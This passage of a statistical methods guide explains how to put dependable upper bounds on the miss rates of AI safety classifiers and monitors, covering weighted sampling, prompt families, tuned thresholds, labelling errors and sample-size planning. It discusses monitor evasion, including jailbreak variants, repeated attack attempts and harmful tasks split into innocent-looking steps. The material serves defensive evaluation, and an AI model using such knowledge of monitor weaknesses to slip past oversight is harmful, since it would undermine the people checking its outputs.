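The result depends on the stake, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − m) because the gambler can't go into debt. At the maximum stake, each harmless exchange multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m). After n harmless exchanges, the gambler has at least 20 dollars if (1 − m)^n is at most 0.05, which is the formula for the exact bound when no misses are observed. In example B, the three small middle-band misses barely reduce the winnings, and the bound is about 2,990 misses, or 88%.

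However, betting the maximum is risky. A single harmful exchange in the low band would have bankrupted the gambler at every m, leaving no upper bound below 100%. Betting half the maximum would let the gambler survive such a find, but the bound in example B would rise to about 5,920 misses, or 94%. In practice, analysts usually adjust the stake as results come in, using only earlier items. With a stake fixed in advance, the guarantee also holds when the team samples each band separately. Adjusting the stake requires more care with the order of the items.

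The extra width at half stakes is small compared with the extra width from older methods that assume only a known maximum. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard example, gives a bound of about 52,300 misses for example B because it allows for values that vary as widely as the limits permit. Betting intervals become narrower when nearly all the values are zero. Some versions also remain valid if the team checks the result after every item, unlike the other methods here.

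### Recall in document searches

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. The other side wants to know the search's recall, which depends on how many relevant documents the search did not retrieve. Reviewers can read only a small sample of the unretrieved documents, which correspond to the unflagged exchanges in example B.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who evaluate their own search have a "perverse incentive to reduce sample size", because a small sample is more likely to contain no relevant documents. The paper compares nine kinds of two-sided interval and recommends a Bayesian one:

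1. For each pile, or each band within it, start with a prior similar to the Jeffreys prior and update it with the reviewed sample.
2. Draw a plausible number of relevant documents for each pile from the resulting distribution.
3. Compute recall from those numbers.
4. Repeat the last two steps 40,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

The second step uses a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for reviewers having already read part of the pile. This matters mostly when they have read a large share of it.

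Webber tested the methods on simulated searches modelled on a legal search competition. The collections held 500,000 to 50 million documents, and reviewers typically read about 0.5% of the unretrieved documents. Treating recall as a simple proportion produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true recall 70% of the time on average. Average coverage was 86% for a normal approximation that accounted for the separate samples, and 95% for the recommended method. The recommended method's intervals were about 0.28 wide, compared with 0.23 for the normal approximation.

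In one 2009 search from the real competition, the estimated recall was 86.5%. The normal approximation gave an interval of 83% to 90%, while the recommended method gave 62% to 88%. The upper bound on the miss rate was therefore 17% with the normal approximation and 38% with the recommended method. The intervals differed because of a sparsely sampled group of documents that no team had retrieved, in which reviewers had found few or no relevant documents.

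In example B, the two-sided interval from this method ends at about 2,530 misses, a miss rate of 86%. Using the 95th percentile as a one-sided bound gives about 1,950 misses, or 83%. Both figures are too low to serve as guaranteed upper limits. If the low band held 1,950 harmful exchanges, reviewers would find none in 14% of samples.

That doesn't contradict the 95% coverage in the simulations, because that figure is an average over many kinds of search. In the legal simulations, recall never exceeded 84% and at least 0.3% of the documents were relevant, whereas the estimated harmful share of all traffic in example B is about 0.05%. Webber did not test one-sided bounds and says an exact method is necessary when a minimum coverage must be guaranteed. The method is a good choice for describing a plausible range, especially when the team has sampled both the flagged and the unflagged exchanges.

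### The bounds for example B compared

The next table gives one-sided 95% bounds. Its last column checks each bound without relying on any of the methods. It gives the probability that 1,000 low-band reviews would find no harmful exchanges if that band alone held as many as the bound allows. For a dependable 95% bound, this probability should be at most 5%.

| Method | Upper bound on misses | Upper bound on miss rate | Chance of finding nothing in the low band |
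|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, half the maximum stake | 5,920 | 94% | 0.2% |
| Exact bound in each band, error divided equally | 3,780 | 90% | 2% |
| Exact bound in each band, 4.5% and 0.5% | 3,250 | 89% | 4% |
| Stringer | 3,030 | 88% | 5% |
| Fay-Feuer gamma | 2,990 | 88% | 5% |
| Betting, maximum stake | 2,990 | 88% | 5% |
| Fay-Kim gamma | 2,330 | 85% | 9% |
| Tiwari gamma | 1,960 | 83% | 14% |
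| Webber's beta-binomial | 1,950 | 83% | 14% |
| Korn-Graubard | 151 | 27% | 86% |

The results at 88% are close to the lowest that any dependable method can give here. Suppose the middle band held no misses and the low band held slightly fewer than 2,931. Reviewers would then find no misses in either band a little over 5% of the time. A method with guaranteed 95% confidence must therefore give a bound of at least 2,931 when the sample contains no misses. The bound must be at least as high for the three misses in example B, unless the method's bound falls when reviewers find more misses.

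A more sophisticated formula therefore can't get a much lower bound from this dataset. The team estimates a miss rate of 13% but can't rule out one of 88%, because it has read only one in 980 of the low-band exchanges. To lower the bound much, it has to read more of them or make an assumption about them. For instance, it could assume that the share of harmful exchanges is at least ten times lower in the low band than in the middle one. The middle band's 97.5% bound of 0.971% would then limit the low band to 0.097%, or about 950 misses. Adding the middle band's 175 gives 1,130 misses and a miss rate of 74%. That result depends mostly on the assumption, so readers would need to see the two together.

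### Severity weights

Sampling weights are calculated from the sampling rates, but severity scores are judgements. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a missed request for weapon instructions is 10 or 1,000 times worse than a missed insult.

Suppose a test has 300 harmful prompts, 30 of them severe. The classifier misses 2 of the 270 ordinary prompts and none of the severe ones. Each ordinary prompt has a severity score of 1. The table shows how the share of total severity that the classifier missed depends on the score for severe prompts. The upper bound comes from exact 97.5% upper bounds on the two miss rates, 11.6% for severe prompts and 2.7% for ordinary ones.

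| Score of a severe prompt | Estimated share of severity missed | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 11.5% |

Raising the score from 10 to 1,000 makes the classifier look 50 times better, although neither the classifier nor the test has changed. The upper bound, however, rises towards 11.6%, the bound for severe prompts alone. As the severe class gets more weight, the weighted figure depends more on the 30 severe prompts and less on the rest of the test.

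Separate results for severe and ordinary prompts are easier to defend. The classifier missed none of the 30 severe prompts, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate, and 2 of the 270 ordinary ones, with an upper bound of 2.3%. (For 95% confidence that both bounds hold, they would be the 11.6% and 2.7% above.) Readers can understand these results without agreeing on a severity ratio, and they can see how few severe prompts were tested. A release rule can also set a separate limit for each class, so that good performance on ordinary prompts can't compensate for poor performance on severe ones.

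Some decisions, such as choosing between two thresholds, still need a single figure. For these, evaluators should set a maximum severity score before the test. Otherwise one unseen miss could be arbitrarily severe, and the sample couldn't provide a valid upper bound on average severity. Once the maximum is set, they can use the Stringer bound or a betting interval. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, and the two misses in example A have scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The observed average is 0.4/300, or 0.13%. The Stringer bound is 0.99% + 0.3 × 0.58% + 0.1 × 0.51%, or 1.22%. The 0.99% term, about four-fifths of the total, allows for unseen misses with the maximum score.

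If severity is capped, the bound covers only capped harm, so evaluators should report any misses above the cap separately. Capping the sampling weights, however, can lower the bound without any new evidence. If the team in example B cut the low band's weight from 980 to 100 to make its estimate more stable, the Fay-Feuer bound would fall from 2,990 misses to about 360 because the calculation would ignore about 90% of the band's traffic.

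### Which method suits which data

| Data | Suggested method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few bands, and the limit on misses must hold | Exact bound in each band, with the error divided in advance | Becomes very wide with many bands |
| Many bands or a separate weight for each item, with few or no misses | Fay-Feuer gamma interval | Coverage supported by simulations but unproven |
| A clustered survey with moderate weights and events in every important part | Korn-Graubard interval | Ignores heavily weighted parts without events |
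| Errors of different sizes with a known maximum | Stringer bound | No general proof of coverage |
| The same, but a proof or repeated checking is necessary | Betting interval | Depends on a staking rule chosen in advance |
| Samples from both flagged and unflagged items, and average coverage is enough | Webber's beta-binomial interval | Upper end too low when a large band has no misses |
| A small class of very severe items | Exact bound for that class alone | Wide unless the class has many test items |
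| A band that reviewers could not sample | None without an assumption about that band | The result depends on the assumption |

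## Related prompts, tuned thresholds and wrong labels

Even an exact upper bound on the miss rate can be too low if the harmful prompts are related to one another, the team tuned the classifier on them, or some labels are wrong.

### Families of related prompts

Harmful prompts take experts a long time to write, so evaluators often expand a small set by rewording, translating or disguising each original. Suppose a team makes 300 prompts by writing ten versions of each of 30 originals. A classifier that catches one version will probably catch most of the others, and one that performs poorly on the topic may miss all ten. The ten versions in a prompt family therefore give less information than ten unrelated prompts.

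The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly outcomes within a family agree. It is 0 if two prompts from the same family have the same outcome no more often than two from different families, and 1 if they always do. If the overall miss rate is p and the classifier has missed one prompt in a family, it misses any other prompt in that family with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With a miss rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.2, that probability is about 21%.

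In a family of m prompts, the variance of the number of misses has one part from the single prompts and one from the pairs:

m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p) = m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective number of prompts, which can replace n in the exact formula. The table shows the results for the 300 prompts from 30 originals, assuming the classifier misses none.

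| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

Suppose the classifier misses every version of 5% of all possible originals and catches everything else. There is a 21% chance that none of those originals is among the 30 in the test. The team would then see no misses in 300 prompts and report an upper bound of 0.99%, although the true rate is 5%.

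If families differ in size, m should be the average family size weighted by size, which is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total number of prompts. For one family of 100 prompts and 200 prompts without relatives, the ordinary average is 1.5 but the weighted average is 34.

### Where to get ρ

Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test with almost no misses. If the classifier misses nothing, all outcomes are the same and the estimate is zero divided by zero. With one miss, the standard estimate, which compares the variation between families with the variation inside them, is exactly zero. With two misses among 30 families of ten prompts, it is 0.11 if both are in the same family and just below zero if they are not, so the design effect is either 2 or 1. A family with one miss and nine catches rules out perfect correlation, but one or two such families aren't enough for a useful estimate.

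The value of ρ therefore has to come from other data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests this approach on maths and coding benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each school maths question, and ρ for variants of the same template was about 0.74. SWE-bench Verified draws its coding tasks from 12 software projects, and differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in outcomes for a typical system, so ρ was about 0.03. With ten items per family, these values give design effects of about 7.7 and 1.3, so there is no sensible default for ρ.

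Using results on 15 other questions and the sampling plan, Qiu predicted that scores on 100 problems from 10 templates would vary 3.49 times as much as scores on 100 problems from 100 templates, and the measured ratio was 3.52. This prediction is harder when failures are rarer. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot.

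For a safety classifier, evaluators could estimate ρ from an earlier version that missed more, or from the current one at a higher threshold. The correlation may differ at the threshold they actually use, so they should show the bound for a range of ρ values, as in the table.

Evaluators who have no trustworthy value for ρ can treat each family as a single observation and count it as failed if the classifier missed any of its prompts. With no misses in 30 families, the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5%. If the families are independent and of equal size, this bound is valid for any ρ, because the share of prompts missed can't exceed the share of families with a miss.

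With two misses, the same rule gives 14.9% if both are in one family and 19.5% if they are in two. The rule is very cautious because it counts a family with one miss in ten as a complete failure. The Stringer bound from auditing can instead use the share missed in each family as the taint, which is 0.2 if both misses are in one family and 0.1 for each family if they are in two. It gives about 10.5% in either case, but it has not been proved to hold in general.

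### Resampling whole families

The usual bootstrap for related items is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole families with replacement and keeps all the prompts in each. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the prompts within each drawn family.

Anglin simulated several texts per person and found the hierarchical bootstrap more accurate when each person wrote a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when each wrote only a few. This happens because the observed miss rate of a family with few prompts already varies by chance, and the hierarchical bootstrap adds that variation a second time. This extra variation is large for families of two prompts and small for families of twenty. Anglin also found that evaluators who calculate intervals from a formula need both the effective number of texts and a multiplier suited to the number of families. The t distribution gives a multiplier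 of 2.05 for 30 families and 2.78 for five, instead of 1.96.

Neither bootstrap can produce misses that the test didn't contain, so if the test had no misses, both intervals have zero width. If both misses in the test with 30 originals are in one family, the cluster bootstrap draws that family zero to three times in the central 95% of redraws, and its interval runs from 0% to 2.0%. If the misses are in two families, the upper limit is 1.67%, the same as for 300 unrelated prompts.

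With few families, the cluster bootstrap can be unreliable even when errors are common. In Qiu's maths tests with 100 problems, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. In the coding tests, coverage was 53% with two projects and 0% with one, because resampling a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of a design effect estimated from pilot data raised coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests. If a test has no misses, the ordinary interval has zero width and multiplying it has no effect, so the design effect has to be used to reduce n in the exact formula instead.

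In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tests models that screen the actions of coding agents, and resamples whole families to calculate intervals. Beno's company sells such a gate. The 1,610 harmful labels in the main test come from only 44 scenarios. With better rule descriptions, one model interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions, down from 77, a drop of 25.8 percentage points with an interval from 13.2 to 40.8. A second test has 16 scenarios. Qiu's results suggest that intervals from so few families may be somewhat too narrow.

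### Repeated outputs

Language models can give a different output each time they receive the same prompt. If a team tests an output classifier on five outputs from each of 300 prompts, it has 1,500 items in 300 families. With a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2 and the effective number of items is 357. More outputs per prompt would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 300/0.8, or 375.

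The team also has to decide what counts as a miss, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In an experiment by Kramár and colleagues on 100 attack prompts, repeating the first attempt independently worked better than letting an attacker model learn from its failures. A classifier can therefore have a low miss rate per attempt but a high one per determined attacker, and the team should state which rate it is reporting.

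### Training runs and test prompts in the Gemini probe paper

Training a probe also involves chance, and Kramár and colleagues kept the best of 100 training runs for each kind of probe. To get error bars, they repeated this selection in simulation:

1. Draw 100 artificial runs from a smoothed version of the real runs' validation and test results.
2. Pick the run with the best validation result and record its test result.
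3. Repeat this 20,000 times and take the middle 95% of the recorded results.

They smooth the results because an ordinary bootstrap would pick the same run repeatedly. The probes' error bars therefore omit the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, which is the only uncertainty the language models' error bars include.

This limits what the comparisons between probes can show. In more than 99.6% of simulated repetitions, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a lower test error than a standard attention probe. That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky training run, but it doesn't show how often the selected probe would have the lower error on a new set of prompts.

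Which kind of variation matters depends on the claim. A company that has deployed one trained probe needs the test-set interval, which estimates how that probe would do on other harmful prompts. If the company plans to retrain the probe for every new model, it needs to include the variation from retraining as well. When the two sources are independent, their variances add, so standard errors of 0.47 and 0.60 percentage points combine to 0.76.

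The formula for the language models' error bars adds nothing for a group without errors, so it would leave out a lot of uncertainty for the probe that raised no false alarms on very long harmless prompts. The paper lists 812 of these prompts, so the exact upper bound on the false alarm rate is 0.37%. This group has a weight of 50 and each attack group has a weight of 5, so a false alarm rate of 0.37% adds as much to the combined error as a miss rate of 3.7% in one attack group.

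### How many prompts were behind the percentages

The interval also depends on the number of test prompts, which readers can sometimes check from the printed percentages. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 attacks hidden in very long prompts and report that one language model missed 6.06% of them. That rate isn't possible with 1,718 prompts, because 104 misses would be 6.05% and 105 would be 6.11%. However, 14 misses in 231 prompts would be 6.06%.

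All but one of the other rates for these attacks also fit 231. For instance, 3.03% is 7/231, 13.42% is 31/231 and 87.88% is 203/231. The exception is a probe trained on long prompts, which missed 1.34%. The total of 231 is inferred from rounded percentages, but it is plausible because the paper says that only 436 of 2,147 long attacks remained after those that overlapped with the training data were removed. By the same arithmetic, all but one of the rates for short attacks fit 431 prompts, though the paper lists 918. The rates for attacks over several turns fit 259, though it lists 320.

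For the three probes that missed none of the long attacks, the exact upper bound on the miss rate is 0.17% with 1,718 prompts but 1.3% with 231. The long attacks may also be related to one another. The team inserted harmful requests at the start of a long prompt full of code, at the end, or just before the last block of code. If every request appears in all three positions, the 231 prompts come from 77 requests, and counting each request once raises the upper bound to 3.8%.

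The jailbreak test is much larger, with 17,108 prompts, but many of them are versions of the same attack. A jailbreak rewords or adds to a prompt to get it past a model's safeguards. Kramár and colleagues applied a list of published jailbreaks to their short attacks. If they used all 918 short attacks, there are about 19 versions of each, and with a ρ of 0.2 the effective number of prompts would be about 3,700. If they used only 431, there are about 40 versions of each, and the effective number would be about 1,900.

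These prompts are also related because each jailbreak was applied to many attacks. If one jailbreak defeats a probe, it may do so for hundreds of prompts. For a claim about jailbreaks that aren't on the list, the number of independent observations is closer to the number of jailbreaks, perhaps a few dozen, than to 17,108.

### Thresholds chosen on the test items

Suppose a team lowers its classifier's threshold until the classifier catches all 300 harmful prompts in the test. The observed miss rate is then zero by construction. A new harmful prompt would have a 1 in 301 chance of scoring below all 300, so the expected miss rate is 0.33%.

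The exact upper bound of 0.99% is still valid. The true miss rate can exceed a value u only if all 300 test prompts came from the higher-scoring part of the population, and the probability of that is (1 − u)^300, the same expression as before. The exact bound is also valid if the team decides in advance to set the threshold so that the classifier misses exactly two test prompts.

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is no longer valid if the team tries many options on the same prompts and reports the one with the best result. Suppose 20 classifiers each have a true miss rate of 1% and their misses are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them misses nothing in 300 prompts is 63%. If the team reports that one, its upper bound of 0.99% is below the true rate. In practice the misses of similar classifiers overlap, which lowers this chance but doesn't remove the problem. Testing the final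 choice on a fresh set of harmful prompts does remove it.

Setting the threshold on harmless prompts keeps the harmful ones out of tuning, but the threshold then depends partly on which harmless prompts were sampled. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied classifiers that read transcripts of AI agents and give each step a suspicion score. For one check, they used only 58 harmless transcripts to set a threshold meant to give a 10% false alarm rate. On the remaining transcripts, the actual rate was between 1% and 13%, depending on the classifier.

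Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold for their main results on the same harmless transcripts they used to measure the false alarm rate, so they choose it again in every bootstrap sample. Their simplest classifier caught 78% of attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. But in 12% of the bootstrap samples, no useful threshold kept false alarms at or below 10%. They count the classifier as catching nothing in those samples, so the interval for the share caught starts at 0%. If they had kept the threshold fixed, the interval would not have shown how close this classifier was to exceeding the false alarm limit.

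They also repeated the analysis over 500 random splits, using separate data to choose the threshold. The share of attacks caught barely changed, but the share caught at the right moment, after the agent starts doing harm and before it finishes, fell by about 12 percentage points on average. For the first measure, the best threshold is always the lowest one that the false alarm limit allows. For the second, they had originally picked the allowed threshold that gave the best timing on the test data, so chance could inflate that result more.

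Pramod and colleagues state that their intervals cover only the choice of transcripts. The intervals leave out randomness in the classifiers' scores, the generated transcripts and the labels. They also ignore that some transcripts are related. The 1,164 harmful transcripts of split-up tasks come from 582 originals, each used once as it was and once with harmless requests mixed in, but the bootstrap draws the two versions separately. Because each original yields only two transcripts, the design effect is at most 2, so this omission could make an interval for the share of harmful transcripts caught at most about 29% too narrow.

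### One wrong label among few misses

In example A, the classifier missed 2 of 300 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 0.67% with a one-sided upper bound of 2.1%. If a reviewer decides that one of the two missed prompts was harmless, the miss rate falls to 0.33% and the bound to 1.6%. If the reviewer instead finds a harmful prompt among those that were labelled harmless and not flagged, the miss rate rises to 1.00% and the bound to 2.6%. Finding that one of the 298 caught prompts was harmless barely changes either figure.

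Labelling errors tend to end up among the misses. Suppose 3 of the 300 prompts are harmless but labelled harmful. A good classifier will usually let them through, and each will count as a miss, so a perfect classifier would appear to have a miss rate of 1%. If the classifier's true miss rate were 0.5%, about two-thirds of its apparent misses would be labelling errors.

Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results on their jailbreak test. They also worried that rewriting an attack as a story could make it harmless, so they count an attack as a success only if it passes the classifier and an automated rater judges the resulting answer at least as harmful as that of a model without safety training. Pramod and colleagues had a language model mark where the harm began in transcripts of split-up tasks. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164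 supposedly harmful transcripts, so they excluded those 105 when calculating the share caught.

Wrong labels can distort a small miss count even when labellers almost always agree. In Beno's dataset, two language models labelled the cases separately and, in a second pass, agreed on 99.95% of labels. If the same rate applied to the 25,111 known labels in the main test, they would disagree on about 13. A model that caught 98.2% of the 1,610 harmful labels missed about 29, so the disagreements are not negligible beside the misses. The two models can also agree on a wrong label.

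### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A team that labels a large sample with a language model or a quick human check can correct for the labeller's known error rates. The standard method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Let π be the true share of harmful items in a sample and q the share that the labeller calls harmful. The labeller's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful items it labels correctly, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless items it labels correctly. The items it calls harmful are a mixture of correct labels and mistakes:

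q = π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp)

Solving for the true share gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the middle band of example B, reviewers found 3 harmful exchanges among 900, so q is 0.333%. Suppose the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The corrected share is

(0.00333 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.26%

The estimate for the whole band falls from 60 misses to 47. If the 400 caught exchanges are labelled correctly, the estimated miss rate falls from 13% to 10.5%.

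The correction is very sensitive to specificity, because nearly all the items are harmless. With a specificity of 99.5%, the corrected share would be −0.19%, which evaluators would have to report as zero. Even if the labeller made no errors on 1,000 harmless exchanges, that check would still allow a false label rate of up to 0.3%, almost as high as the 0.333% being corrected. For events this rare, it is usually better for an expert to check every item the labeller called harmful.

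Checking the items labelled harmful doesn't recover the harmful ones that the labeller overlooked. If experts check every positive label, the specificity is in effect 100% and the true harmful share is q/Se, where q is the share confirmed as harmful and Se is the labeller's sensitivity. In the low band, finding no misses in 1,000 exchanges gave an upper bound of about 2,930 misses. With a sensitivity of 90%, the bound rises to 2,930/0.9, or about 3,260.

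The estimate of the labelling model's sensitivity also has to be accurate for the items the classifier missed. The labelling model may miss the same subtle requests as the classifier, especially if the two had similar training. If it labels only 50% of those items correctly, and its specificity is 99.9%, the middle band holds an estimated 84 misses rather than 47. A sensitivity measured on obvious attacks would be too high for these items, making the estimated number of misses too low.

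### Reviewing the misses again

An expert should recheck every miss, since there are few and each has a large effect on the result. But rechecking only the misses can lower the miss count and never raise it. Reviewers who know an item is a miss may also look for reasons to call it harmless.

The team should therefore mix the misses with a random sample of the catches and of the unflagged items labelled harmless, and hide the classifier's decisions from the reviewers. The catches show whether the reviewers apply the same standard to everything. If the reviewers call one of the two misses in example A harmless, but also 10% of the catches, the original definition of a harmful prompt was probably too broad, and the team needs to relabel the whole set rather than delete one miss. Any additional misses would be among the unflagged items labelled harmless.

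The review should also confirm that the classifier judged each item. Pramod and colleagues found that one language model, on its default settings, used its whole output limit on reasoning before giving a score. Their program recorded each missing score as the lowest level of suspicion, so the classifier appeared to do no better than chance. With reasoning switched off, it separated harmful from harmless transcripts almost perfectly. They recommend counting how many different scores a classifier produces, which had dropped from 303 to 10 in the faulty run.

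## Planning how much more evidence to collect

Even with independent prompts and correct labels, the upper bound from a test may be too high to support a decision. In example A, 2 misses in 300 prompts give a one-sided 95% bound of 2.1%, so the team cannot claim that the miss rate is below 1%. The team can calculate how many more prompts it needs before writing them.

### From the claim to the number of prompts

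To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most u, the team needs about 3/u prompts if the classifier misses none of them, by the rule of three. To plan for a larger number of misses, the team holds that number fixed and increases the number of prompts in the calculation until the exact upper bound falls to u.

| Claimed upper bound | 0 misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
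| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

Making the bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many prompts. If the prompts come in families, the team multiplies the required number of prompts by the design effect. With ten versions of each original and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the team needs about 840 prompts instead of 299.

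A good classifier often fails the smallest plan. If the true miss rate is 0.3%, less than a third of the 1% limit, the chance of no misses in 299 prompts is 0.997^299, or 41%. The next table shows how often classifiers with different true miss rates would pass each of five plans. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would pass any one of these plans at most 5% of the time.

| Plan | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.3% | True rate 0.5% |
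|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in 299 | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| At most 1 in 473 | 92% | 59% | 32% |
| At most 2 in 628 | 97% | 71% | 39% |
| At most 3 in 773 | 99% | 80% | 46% |
| At most 5 in 1,049 | over 99% | 90% | 57% |

A classifier would need a true miss rate of about 0.035%, or 1/28 of the limit, to have a 90% chance of passing the first plan. The team should estimate the true rate from earlier tests and choose a plan that a classifier with that rate would probably pass. If the team expects a rate of 0.3% and can run only 299 prompts, the test will more likely than not fail to support the claim it wanted to make.

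### Adding prompts until the result looks good

A team that planned for 299 prompts and sees one miss may be tempted to continue to 473, where one miss would be acceptable. If a second miss appears, it can continue to 628, and so on. Each test has an error rate of at most 5% on its own, but the team gets several chances to pass, so the overall error rate can exceed 5%.

Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 1%. The classifier passes at 299 prompts in 5.0% of cases, first passes at 473 in another 2.6%, at 628 in 1.8%, and at 773 in 1.4%. In total, it passes in 10.7% of cases, more than double the intended error rate. If the team kept adding prompts without limit, the classifier would be certain to pass eventually, although this could take an enormous number of prompts.

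The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts in advance and report the bound for however many misses occur. One miss in 299 prompts gives a bound of 1.58%. The team can also plan two stages and divide the 5% between them. With 2.5% for each stage, the classifier passes if it misses none of the first 368 prompts or at most one of the first 555. These numbers are higher than the 299 and 473 needed for single-stage tests because the classifier has a second chance to pass.

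A team that wants to check the result after every prompt can use a confidence sequence. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) defines this as a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, however long the series. The bound therefore remains valid even if the team looks at the data to decide when to stop. One way to build such a sequence is to divide the allowed error probability among all possible sample sizes, as *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does.

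The betting method from the section on weighted misses gives another stopping rule. If the limit is 1% and the hoped-for miss rate is 0.3%, each caught prompt multiplies the gambler's money by 0.997/0.99, or about 1.007, and each miss multiplies it by 0.3. The classifier passes when a starting stake of $1 reaches $20.

| Misses so far | Prompts needed, number fixed in advance | Prompts needed, checking after each one |
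|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 426 |
| 1 | 473 | 598 |
| 2 | 628 | 769 |
| 3 | 773 | 941 |

A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing this rule. One with a true rate of 0.3% will always pass eventually, after about 880 prompts on average. The fixed plan needs slightly fewer prompts, 773, but fails the same classifier a fifth of the time. The continuous rule therefore suits a team that can keep producing prompts and doesn't know the true rate well. The team must choose the hoped-for rate before the test, because the stakes depend on it.

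### Where more labels help most

In a weighted sample such as example B, the team must also decide which items to label. Reviewers in that example have already read every flagged exchange, so more labels can only come from the middle and low bands.

Suppose the team keeps its estimate of 60 misses in the middle band and wants an upper bound of 20% on the miss rate. With 400 harmful exchanges caught, a 20% miss rate means 100 misses, so at most 40 of the low band's 980,000 exchanges may be harmful, or about one in 24,500. To rule out more than 40, reviewers would have to read about 73,400 low-band exchanges without finding anything harmful.

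| Upper bound wanted | Harmful exchanges allowed in the low band | Low-band reviews needed, none harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,540 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 340 | 8,600 |
| 30% | 111 | 26,300 |
| 20% | 40 | 73,400 |

At a minute per exchange, the last row would take over 1,200 hours. A formula that accounts for the shrinking number of unread exchanges reduces the sample only to about 70,700 exchanges. The plan could also fail for a classifier that meets the target. If the low band held ten harmful exchanges, the true miss rate would be 15%, but reviewers would find at least one of them more than half the time.

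Reading more of the low band cannot take the bound below 13%, because the estimated 60 misses in the middle band alone give that rate. The 97.5% bound for the middle band is 175 misses, so the miss rate could be 30% even if the low band contained no misses. To support a 20% bound properly, the team would also have to reduce the uncertainty about the middle band, for instance by reading its other 17,100 exchanges.

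Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey statistics, divides a fixed number of labels among bands in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is a band's size and p its harmful share. If the low band's harmful share is one in 10,000, it gets about 90% of the unflagged reviews. It would get none if the team used the observed share of zero, so the team has to plan with a plausible nonzero rate for any band without observed misses.

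Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, which covers how to monitor classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail messages into categories such as travel and invoices. In their example, a random sample of 5,000 emails contains 246 that belong to the category. The classifier finds 138 of them and misses 108, so its recall is 56.1%. The margin of error is 6.2 percentage points, wider than the service's target of 5 points.

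One proposal is to sample flagged and unflagged mail separately, dividing the labels between them to estimate recall as precisely as possible. For a production classifier with about the same recall, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires labeling 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails, or 4,605 in total. About 94% of the labels go to unflagged mail because it contains all the misses.

By this formula, extra sampling of the flagged mail contributes little to this precision. Without the extra sampling, the service would need about 4,690 labels, only 2% more. Most of the improvement over the first estimate comes from using the share of mail that the classifier flags, which the service already knows. With the estimates from example B, the formula would put more than 98% of the labels in unflagged traffic.

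Shang and colleagues rely on the normal approximation, which they say requires at least 5 or 10 items in each of the four outcomes. Their classifiers miss a third or more of the relevant mail, so they easily meet this requirement. A safety classifier with one or two observed misses doesn't. The team can still use the formula to divide its labels, but it should calculate the final bound by an exact method.

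### Sampling by a second score

Most of the low band is harmless, so random sampling there wastes nearly every label. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of randomly drawn items needed to estimate recall is proportional to

R(1 − R) / (w²ε)

where R is the recall, w the desired precision and ε the harmful share of all items. If one exchange in 2,000 is harmful, measuring a 5% miss rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 910,000 labels.

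A second classifier can show reviewers where to look. It should be a different kind of model trained on different data, so that it is less likely to overlook the same items. The team runs it on every unflagged exchange and samples those with high scores more often. If q is an exchange's chance of selection in one draw, and reviewers make n draws, the estimated number of misses is

(1/n) · (sum of 1/q over the harmful exchanges drawn)

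and its variance is

(1/n) · [(sum of 1/q over all M misses in the band) − M²]

A miss that the second classifier also considers safe has a small q, so it adds a lot to the variance.

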